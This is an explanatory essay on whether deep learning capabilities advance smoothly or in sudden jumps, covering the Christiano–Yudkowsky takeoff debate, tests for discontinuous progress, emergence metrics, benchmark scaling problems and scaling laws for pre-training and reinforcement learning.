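# Smooth scaling curves and sudden capability jumps in deep learning

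## The disagreement over gradual and sudden AI progress

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of examples, rather than following rules written out by engineers. Most advances in AI since about 2012 have come from it, including the language models behind today's chatbots. Researchers agree that these systems have become far more capable over that time, but disagree about whether the progress has been gradual or sudden. Some see fairly steady trends, which anyone can extend by a year or two to get a rough idea of the next systems. Others expect abilities to appear all at once, with no sign of them in the earlier trend, and think this has already happened more than once.

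Whether AI progress is gradual or sudden matters to anyone who must write a safety test, a law or a security plan before the system it covers exists. If abilities follow a visible trend, people can practice on this year's systems, which are weaker versions of next year's. If abilities jump, there may be no warning before the jump. The essay *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that sudden progress may still be safer in one respect, because it gives researchers a clear point at which to stop, such as before switching on a particle collider or setting off the first atomic bomb. When abilities grow gradually, researchers may take each small step without considering the risk. The essay presents this as a guess based on very few cases.

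People in this debate often use the word "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the sudden version as people commonly discussed it a decade or two ago: a small team with little computing power builds a program that improves itself from unimpressive to superhuman within days, weeks or perhaps months. The record of deep learning shows only how abilities have grown so far, but both camps draw on it when they argue about what comes later.

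### How engineers build and test a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It computes these probabilities with its parameters, the adjustable numbers mentioned above. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training begins with random parameters. The model is given a passage from a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code, and it predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. This stage, called pre-training, covers hundreds of billions or trillions of words.

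The loss is the average error of these predictions. For a single word, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gave that word a one in four chance has a loss of about 1.39, one that gave it an even chance has a loss of about 0.69, and one that was certain and right has a loss of zero, so lower is better. The loss falls a little whenever the model gives the right word a slightly higher probability, even if its first guess is still wrong.

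Engineers can lower the loss by adding parameters, data, or compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The three are linked because training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. Better methods also lower the loss. The presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* includes them in "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. By this measure, a method that reaches the same result with half the operations is equivalent to doubling compute.

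Pre-training produces a model that is good at continuing text, and companies then train it further to make it useful. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since 2024 companies have relied on this method to produce reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models use more compute on each question, so a company can raise test scores by spending more on running a model as well as on training it.

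Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing software bugs, with an agreed scoring method. When every model scores near zero, a benchmark cannot show which ones are close to solving the tasks. When the leading models score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation, it can no longer show which of them is better. Scores on a single benchmark therefore tend to follow an S-shaped curve even when the underlying ability improves steadily. A growing share of tests involves agents, which are models connected to software that lets them run programs, search the web, keep notes and try again after a failure. Improving this software, called the scaffold, can raise an agent's score even when the model stays the same.

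### Two expectations

The best-known statement of the gradual view is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still be very valuable, and people would use it. Weaker AIs will therefore have already changed the world substantially by the time a world-transforming one arrives. Christiano expressed this view as a measurable claim that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3 or 4% that he gave as the usual rate.

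Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had long argued for sudden change. In September 2021 he went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in a written conversation that MIRI later published (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He grants that every breakthrough has a precursor, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. He argues that chimpanzees share nearly all of the human brain's design but have built no spaceships, and that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

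Yudkowsky's neatest example comes from nuclear physics. He compares a pile in which each neutron releases an average of 0.999 further neutrons with one in which each releases 1.001. If both start with a thousand neutrons, after ten thousand generations the first has effectively none left and the second has about 22 million. The process is continuous, but a difference of 0.2 percent determines whether the reaction dies out or grows exponentially. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can improve itself may cross a similar threshold.

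Christiano rejects the analogy, mainly on economic grounds. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky that autumn, he offers two rules of thumb: giant leaps are surprising where many people are working on a problem and making steady progress, and many people will work on a problem that is worth a lot of money. He allows for leaps in neglected fields but expects them to become rarer as the stakes rise. He responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was never selecting for the ability to build spaceships, whereas engineers constantly select for usefulness, so usefulness should increase more evenly in AI than it did among primates.

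Yudkowsky saw that these rules depend heavily on where one draws the boundary of a field. Companies were spending billions on better software when a team of about fifteen at the AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, but hardly anyone else was attempting that kind of software on that scale. He expects the decisive AI system to come from an area where similarly few others are working, or at least sees no reason why it should not.

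In the transcript "Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky", Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who joined the discussion a week later, put the difference more precisely. She considered how long each AI system would need to improve itself to a superhuman level with no human help. For the systems of 2021, that might be "never". She suggests that Yudkowsky expects the time to drop from "never" straight to something fairly short, while Christiano expects it to drop to a very long time and then shrink over the years, perhaps by half each year. Both men accept that an AI needing two years will come before an AI needing two hours, but they disagree about how long before.

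### Continuous does not mean slow

Christiano's view is often called "slow takeoff", a label that has caused a good deal of confusion. He wrote that slower takeoff means faster progress, because he expects AI to start changing the world earlier, well before the most powerful systems exist. Yudkowsky objected that people who hold the gradual view usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that newcomers take "slow" to mean that nothing much will happen soon, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

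Smooth growth can still be fast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists among its sources an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. On a logarithmic scale, that growth is a straight line with no jumps. At that rate, capacity would grow about 3.3-fold in a year and 380-fold in five years, and at any moment half of it would be less than seven months old. Someone who waited to worry until capacity reached an eighth of some dangerous level would have 21 months before it reached that level.

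If the doublings speed up, even less time remains. Christiano and colleagues discuss a case in which AI output doubles once a year while humans do the research. After AI takes over the research, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three, and so on. If the halving never stopped, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into one year. Shortages of chips, electricity or something else would presumably prevent this. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, calls the speed of such self-improvement one of the biggest uncertainties in his picture of the future. He thinks it could fizzle out for lack of compute or "go vertical".

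A real jump in capability can be harmless. AlphaGo was a sudden, large improvement over earlier Go programs, but it changed little outside Go and AI research.

### Four things that can jump separately

People disagree partly because they are watching different quantities. The compute-centric presentation distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast its effect on the world grows. It helps to go further and separate the inputs to AI (money, staff, compute, data), the ability that tests measure, the practical use people make of AI, and the public's awareness of it. Any one of these four can change smoothly while another changes abruptly.

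Computer Go is an example of how a jump in inputs can produce a jump in ability. Single programmers had often set the standard before DeepMind, a well-funded laboratory, took up the problem. Christiano expected a graph of playing strength against research spending to look fairly regular. Yudkowsky was willing to suppose so, but pointed out that strength over time would still have shot up because spending did. Whether progress looks smooth can therefore depend on whether it is plotted against time or resources.

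How much an AI system is used depends only loosely on its ability. Yudkowsky gives the example of a driverless car that can handle 99% of road situations, which he considers almost worthless economically. The last small gain in ability would add most of the car's economic value at once, unless regulators still kept it off the road. Commercial decisions can also make smooth progress look sudden. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming assistant, Yudkowsky described it as having popped into existence one day at a high level. Christiano replied that such models improve continuously as they grow, and that the size of each visible step depends on when a company chooses to release one.

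People's surprise is the least reliable guide to how suddenly AI has progressed. Yudkowsky recalled that his greatest shock over Go was learning that the first version of AlphaGo had beaten a professional. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game without human examples, surprised him less because he was expecting that sort of thing by then, although he thought it might be the larger achievement.

### Trend lines before and after the fact

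Because AlphaGo came up so often, Christiano tried to estimate how far ahead of the trend it was. He first got five or six years, using the handicap stones that weaker Go players receive. He then recalculated in Elo points, a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is sixteen years' worth of progress in about five, or eleven years ahead of the trend. He subtracted some for the extra hardware the system used during play and for a rating method that overrates the strongest programs, and settled on roughly ten years, which he conceded was "just a lot bigger than 5".

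Yudkowsky distrusted this use of trend lines, especially the choice to measure Go strength in stones. He suspected that someone looking back can always find a measure that makes the past seem orderly, and wrote that "trend lines permit anything". Christiano could answer that his graph of earlier Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, so he had not fitted the line afterwards. But the graph does not show that anybody had used the line to forecast AlphaGo, and Yudkowsky did not remember researchers announcing a year ahead that they would challenge the champions. He had not foreseen AlphaGo's success either. Skilled forecasters gave it a 20% chance against the champion Lee Sedol, and he had not disagreed.

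Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about GPT-3 in much the same way. To Yudkowsky, many abilities seemed to have appeared at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano noted that OpenAI had spent about a hundred times more on GPT-3. Christiano also asked whether a graph of loss against model size would look distinctive as a model reached what Yudkowsky calls the core of generality. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, had made such graphs jump, and Christiano thought it had not, or not by much. Yudkowsky then said that the decisive technology might at first be not much better at familiar tasks but improve much faster on tasks few people were testing, in which case a smooth loss curve alone would not prove him wrong.

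Christiano and Yudkowsky each named some evidence that would bear on their disagreement. Christiano said that any big break in the relation between model size and performance would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. So would frequent changes in method that each lowered the loss as much as making the model ten times larger; he expected perhaps one change that large in any given important task. Yudkowsky predicted that the time between an AI becoming competent at a narrow task and surpassing the best humans at it would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. He also said that if a single project to build human-level AI spent more than $50 billion, observers should lean slightly towards Christiano's view.

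A test case appeared within weeks. The program EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, and Yudkowsky presented it as close to a refutation of Christiano's view. By one outside estimate, the earlier system would have needed four times as many frames. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so he did not find another fourfold gain extraordinary, especially on a benchmark that few people were trying hard to beat. The two could not settle the matter. Christiano rightly noted that an event to which he would have given a 10% chance is weak evidence against him until someone also counts all the unsurprising results to which he gave 90%. Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had himself posted a graph that he called an "iota of evidence" for Christiano.

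Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on almost anything, and Yudkowsky mostly declined to give numbers, although both later put probabilities on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their forecasts for Codex show why bets were hard to find. Christiano suggested that its revenue might quickly reach a starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. Almost any outcome would fit a forecast that wide, so its success would be weak evidence for his view. But Yudkowsky also said that over a few years he would usually extend an existing trend as Christiano would, so a run of smooth years supports Christiano less than it might seem. Large breaks in well-funded, crowded areas of AI would be more informative, since Christiano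 had said in advance that those should be rare.

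## Tests for calling a capability change discontinuous

Christiano's estimate that AlphaGo came about ten years early is one way of measuring a jump. Researchers use several others, which can give opposite answers about the same event. Part of the confusion comes from two different kinds of change. A level jump is a one-off step above the trend line, after which progress may go on at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate itself, with or without a step. Suppose a score y has been rising with time t along the line y = a + bt, and something happens at time T. From then on the line becomes

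y = a + bt + c + d(t − T)

where c is the size of the level jump and d is the change in slope. A new training method that adds 20 points to every later model, but leaves the yearly gain as it was, has a c of 20 and a d of zero.

### Years of progress at the old rate

Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa and others at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives their procedure. For each new point in a historical record, they estimated the earlier rate of progress r and calculated

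D = (new value − last value) / r − (years since the last value)

In their example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so it came 95 years early. The formula subtracts the time that has passed, so D is zero if a technology stagnates for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress all at once. The group called a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large".

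Estimating the earlier rate takes some judgement. The researchers assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly followed another curve, and they decided by eye where the current trend had begun. They did not test points with fewer than two predecessors. They labelled a jump "robust" only if the earlier trend was regular enough to make the new point a clear departure from it.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in areas such as bridge spans, explosives and flight speed. Twenty of them jumped ten or more years ahead of the previous trend at least once, and fifteen jumped a hundred or more years ahead. Only ten events produced a robust jump of over a century. One was the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. The researchers picked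 trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these proportions are at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

Neither of the two AI cases jumped ten years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. The only notable irregularity is a four-year jump in 2008, when a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead just as the list's organisers introduced faster computers. In image recognition, the neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the pictures in the 2012 ImageNet competition, while every entrant in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend on a plot of the error rate, four on a plot of its logarithm and six on a plot of its reciprocal.

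These results rule out only very large jumps. A ten-year threshold suits technologies with long histories, such as ships and cathedrals, but deep learning's run of successes began only in about 2012. A quantity that doubles every seven months, as the world's AI computing capacity may be doing, would have to grow about 145,000-fold at once to jump ten years ahead of its trend. A two-year jump would fall well short of the threshold, but it could still ruin a safety plan.

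The formula can also miss slope changes, because it measures each point separately. Around the arrival of jet-powered cars, the yearly gain in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour, yet AI Impacts found no ten-year jump when it treated all the records as one linear trend. Superconductors showed both a jump and a faster rate of progress. A material discovered in 1987 raised the highest working temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

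### Failed extrapolation from smaller models

Another test uses model size instead of time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to some model size and then rises well above it. The definition doesn't specify numerically how flat the early part must be or how badly the extrapolation must fail. Wei and colleagues also warn that scoring rules that give no credit for partly correct answers can hide gradual improvement.

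BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, comes with two formulas that make the idea more exact. They start from the scores of a series of models, ordered from smallest to largest. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest score belongs to the larger model. Then

linearity = I / root mean square of the steps between neighbouring models

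breakthroughness = I / root median square of the same steps

If five models score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, every step is 10, and linearity and breakthroughness both equal 4. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40, linearity falls to 2.2 and breakthroughness rises to 40, because the one big step raises the mean of the squared steps but leaves their median at 1.

Both formulas use the order of the models but ignore the size differences between them, so a wide gap between two models can be mistaken for a breakthrough. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that the two measures were not enough to sort tasks reliably, and also used manual inspection of the curves to select twelve linear tasks and six breakthrough tasks.

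Whether a scaling curve jumps can also depend on the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to count and add, using hundreds of seeds. With the same data and settings, some seeds gave a nearly straight line across model sizes and others gave a sudden leap. Most published scaling curves show a single run at each size, so readers cannot tell whether a curve would have the same shape with other seeds.

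### Breaks in the rate of progress

To detect a slope change, analysts fit one line to the data before some date and another to the data after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, or (b + d)/b in the notation above. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe how Anthropic does this for its own models, splitting the trend at a particular earlier model and treating a ratio above 1 as a sign of acceleration. The method's weakness is that anyone who has seen the graph can choose the split that gives the largest ratio.

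A statistical criterion can make that choice instead. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares eight candidate curves. They include a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a line with at most one break. To decide whether a break is justified, Epoch AI uses the Bayesian information criterion,

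BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where n is the number of data points, k is the number of quantities the curve has to estimate, and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. The curve with the lowest BIC wins. With 20 data points, each extra quantity costs about 3, so a break has to improve the fit by more than that to be worth including.

This form of the criterion assumes independent errors, but successive models from one company share methods and data, so a break may look better supported than it is. A fit that requires its two lines to meet also cannot represent a jump in level, and will show one as a change in slope.

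### Forecasts made in advance

The remaining test compares an outcome with a forecast written down beforehand. This deals with Yudkowsky's complaint about trend lines drawn after the fact. But it measures expectations, and a bad miss may show only that the forecaster knew little about the subject. Christiano's point about EfficientZero, that a miss means little without a count of the hits, also applies here, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% ranges should miss one time in five. The scale also has to stay the same, which is not guaranteed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 change to the statistical model behind its capability index.

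### One release above the line

An invented example shows how these tests can give different results. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year, with a new release every three months. The first eight releases score 100, 102.5 and so on, up to 117.5. The trend predicts 120 for the ninth, but it scores 126, a level the trend would have reached about seven months later. The tenth scores 122.5, which is exactly on the original trend.

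Suppose also that training compute normally triples each year, and that the company trained the ninth model with about twice the usual compute for its date. All ten models then lie on one straight line on a graph of score against compute.

| Test | After the ninth release | After the tenth release |
|---|---|---|
| Years at the old rate | 0.6 years early; the threshold is 10 | No new record to test |
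| Emergence | No: smaller models already had the ability | No |
| Linearity (even steps would give 8, then 9) | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Breakthroughness (even steps would give 8, then 9) | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Slope ratio, all releases | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Slope ratio, record-setting releases only | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Forecast: the trend plus or minus 4 points, at 80% | Miss | Hit |

The AI Impacts test is far from positive, since the ninth release would have needed a score of 220 to count as discontinuous. The two BIG-bench measures move towards a breakthrough, but only because the ninth model is so much larger than the eighth. Adding the tenth model, which falls between them in compute, partly fills the gap and restores most of the linearity.

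The slope ratio gives the strongest signal but is the least stable. It is 2.2 if the later line starts at the seventh release and 1.5 if it starts at the fifth. Including the tenth release lowers the ratio to 1.2, but some analysts count only models that set a new record, which the tenth does not. According to a statement that a reader quotes under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic follows this rule and left out a later model that scored below the company's best. Under this rule, the ratio in the invented case would stay at 2.2 until a release scored above 126. If later releases followed the old line, that would happen nine months after the jump, and the ratio would drop to 1.0.

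No breakpoint test could have distinguished a step from a steeper slope using the ninth release alone, since both fit a single point. A step would have put the tenth release at 128.5, and a slope change that began just after the eighth would have put it at 134.5. A score of 122.5 fits neither and suggests that the ninth was a one-off. The forecaster's miss still counts, but one miss in ten is fewer than the two expected from 80% ranges.

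### Dates, compute and the length of the record

The invented index looks jumpy when plotted against time but regular when plotted against resources, as Christiano expected of computer Go. The plot against time is more relevant to someone planning for next year, while someone asking whether larger models behave unpredictably needs to see how the index changes with compute.

The threshold at which a capability appears can also depend on whether scale is measured by model size or training compute. Wei and colleagues list the scales at which two DeepMind models first did better than chance on roughly half the subjects of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Gopher needed 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla needed 70 billion, a fourfold difference, but both took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train.

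Wide gaps between model sizes can make smooth growth look sudden. Wei and colleagues describe a significant jump on a word-meaning test between versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. With no model in between, a steady climb would have looked the same. Gaps between releases have a similar effect on graphs of capability over time. In one version of its analysis, Epoch AI draws a sloping line between successive records instead of a flat line followed by a step, so that more frequent releases alone do not look like faster progress.

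A short record makes a discontinuity harder to identify than a sparse one does. If the invented releases typically scatter by about one point around their line, then after eight of them a standard 95% prediction range for the ninth extends about 3 points either side of the trend, and a departure of 6 points is unusual. After only three releases, the range for the fourth extends about 23 points either side, so the same departure would not be unusual. AlexNet had only two years of earlier results behind it, so its estimated lead of three to six years is measured against almost no trend.

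### Whether a point is always worth the same

AlexNet's lead also doubled when the researchers plotted its errors differently. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis argued that this problem affects every measure of AI capability. Slopes and jumps have a definite size only on an interval scale, such as Celsius, where equal differences represent equal amounts. Benchmark scores are not on an interval scale. Someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly is probably better at mathematics than someone who answers four, but nobody can say by how much.

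Combining many benchmarks does not remove the difficulty, in Lewis's view. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general capability, assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a percentage. With α equal to 1, moving from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and moving from 50% to 88% counts as two. A straight line in place of the S-curve would make the second gain only 1.65 times the first, and by Lewis's account a clipped straight line fits the data about equally well.

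Lewis thinks which curve is chosen matters less than the assumption that every benchmark follows the same one. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. Designers also build new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If the new benchmarks separate models more sharply than the old ones did, and the assumed curve does not fully correct for this, steady progress will look like acceleration. Epoch AI, by contrast, describes its scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

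A serious objection to the slope ratio is that it depends on the index's units. If someone rescales the invented index so that its value doubles with every 10 points, the old trend gains one unit in its first year and two in its second. The slope ratio is then 2, even though no event occurred.

The usual reply is to choose axes with real units. In an earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Vaintrob shares most of Lewis's worries but is more comfortable with measures such as the time people save with AI help, the profits an agent earns, the length of the tasks it can finish and Elo ratings, which translate into odds of winning. Lewis accepts that these units are real but doubts that they measure capability. Claude Opus 4.5 could finish tasks of about 293 minutes half the time, and Opus 4.6 tasks of about 719 minutes. That single update added more minutes than all earlier progress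 combined, but it was 1.3 doublings. Lewis considers money the least bad option because it measures something people care about. Even so, one reader replied that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, the company's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

A better reply, to my mind, would give up on the size of the jump and keep only its timing.

In the invented example, the ninth release scores 126, and the ordinary trend reaches that score about seven months later. Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis doesn't change this seven-month gap, because it depends only on which models score higher and when they came out. Similarly, if an index has followed a straight line for years, a sudden departure is surprising whatever its points mean.

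The drawback is that nobody can measure the gap until other models catch up, and those models may use methods copied from the one that jumped. After AlexNet, many ImageNet competitors moved to neural networks, so we can't know when the older methods would have reached 16.4% error.

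## Scaling experiments on training loss

In a scaling experiment, researchers train every model in the comparison themselves, so the results, unlike the AlexNet record, don't depend on what competitors happen to build. They first fix a network design, a source of text and a rule for each setting of the training program. Then they train dozens or hundreds of fairly small models, varying the number of parameters and the amount of text, and record the final loss of each. They fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results and extend it to predict the loss of a much larger model. If they can afford to, they then train the large model and see how close the prediction was.

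If a model improved suddenly, its loss would fall well below the curve. Christiano said this kind of break would count against his view.

### From Kaplan's power laws to Chinchilla

The best-known early laws for language models came mostly from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. When the models had plenty of text and training time, the loss followed

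L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant. This is a power law, which means that each doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 0.95. At that rate it takes about 13 doublings, or some 9,000 times as many parameters, to halve the loss. Similar laws held for the amount of text and for compute. The shape of the network mattered little: the ratio of its width to its depth could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend among their largest models, although they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

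Two years later, a team at DeepMind put that flattening into the formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens.

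The two groups agreed that the loss falls smoothly but gave different advice on how to use extra compute. With ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about 3.2-fold. They traced part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Engineers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, so they overestimated the loss of models trained on less text. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best achievable loss bends slightly away from a pure power law as compute grows.

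Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice on DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. They predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on at least four times as much text, would make better use of the same compute. The resulting model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The earlier advice was drawn from a smooth curve, but it had led several companies to build models that were too big for the roughly 300 billion tokens they were trained on.

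The Chinchilla formula needed a correction of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results by reading the colours of the points in a published graph. They found that the original constants fitted these points badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early and partly because the paper had rounded its exponents. The original constants implied that a model should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla itself had 20. The corrected formula agrees with Chinchilla:

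L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### The predicted gain from a larger model

The table applies the corrected formula to models with 20 tokens per parameter. The model in each row has ten times the parameters and ten times the training text of the one above, so it uses about a hundred times the compute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (first row = 1) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
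|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.18, but each removes about 56% of the loss remaining above the floor of 1.817. Doubling both the middle model's parameters and its training text would lower its loss by only 0.07. The three models assign the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 8.0%, 11.9% and 14.2%, and no model could exceed 16.2% on this text. These figures give no indication of a size at which a model would start to reason or write working programs.

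The table's last row lies well outside the range of the original experiments, where the choice of constants matters more. For the smallest model, the original and corrected constants give the same loss to within 0.001. For the largest, the original constants give 1.897 and the corrected ones give 1.955, a difference equal to a third of the reduction in loss expected from the last hundredfold increase. An error in a scaling law can therefore be too small to notice in small models but grow steadily as the forecast extends further.

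### Forecasts of GPT-4 and later models

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the most famous forecast of this kind. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting the curve L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to smaller models trained with the same methods. None of them used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run, and measured loss on internal code that it had excluded from the training data. It describes the prediction as highly accurate but does not state the error. Outsiders cannot calculate the error because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

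OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The formula was

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. OpenAI calls its prediction very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. The method works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts. It therefore cannot predict the arrival of an ability that the small models lack entirely, which is the case that most worries people who expect jumps.

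GPT-4 reversed an earlier trend on one task, Hindsight Neglect. The task describes a bet, including the odds and the outcome, and asks whether the person was right to take it. The answer should depend on the odds, but larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, apparently because they gave too much weight to the outcome. Extending that trend would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still. OpenAI used the task to illustrate that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

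Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one of a set of openly released models, reports a more recent forecast. The Marin team wrote down a prediction in advance for the final loss of its largest run, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The prediction used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the actual loss. This is impressive, although by the corrected Chinchilla formula, 0.2% of the loss of a model that size corresponds to about 10% of its training compute.

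However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey by Li and colleagues that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and those built from small models unreliable. Researchers also disagree about the form of the equation. *Skaling* (2026) combines the effects of model size and data differently from the Chinchilla formula. When both formulas are fitted to only part of one collection of training runs, the *Skaling* formula's error far beyond the fitted range is about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, but the errors are nearly equal when both are fitted to the whole collection.

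A shortage of text may cause a larger departure. Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than their models needed, so their formula treats every token as new. Companies are now running short of new text and have begun to reuse old text, which a model generally learns less from. All these problems concern the slope or curvature of the line, not a sudden drop in the loss at some particular size.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

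Pre-training laws cover a shrinking part of how companies build a model. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its reasoning model o3 as on o1, its predecessor, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to find out whether this stage is predictable too. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. After an early phase of rapid improvement, which they left out of the fit, the share of problems solved followed an S-shaped curve:

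R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. In their longest run B was about 1.7. With that value, a model has made 2% of its total gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M and 98% at ten times M. The curve is smooth, but anyone who tested the model only at the first and last of these points would see a jump from 2% to 98% of the gain.

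For that run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction, and the fitted ceiling was 0.645. A power law of the kind used for pre-training did much worse because it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. When they dropped some of the early results, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve's stayed at 0.645.

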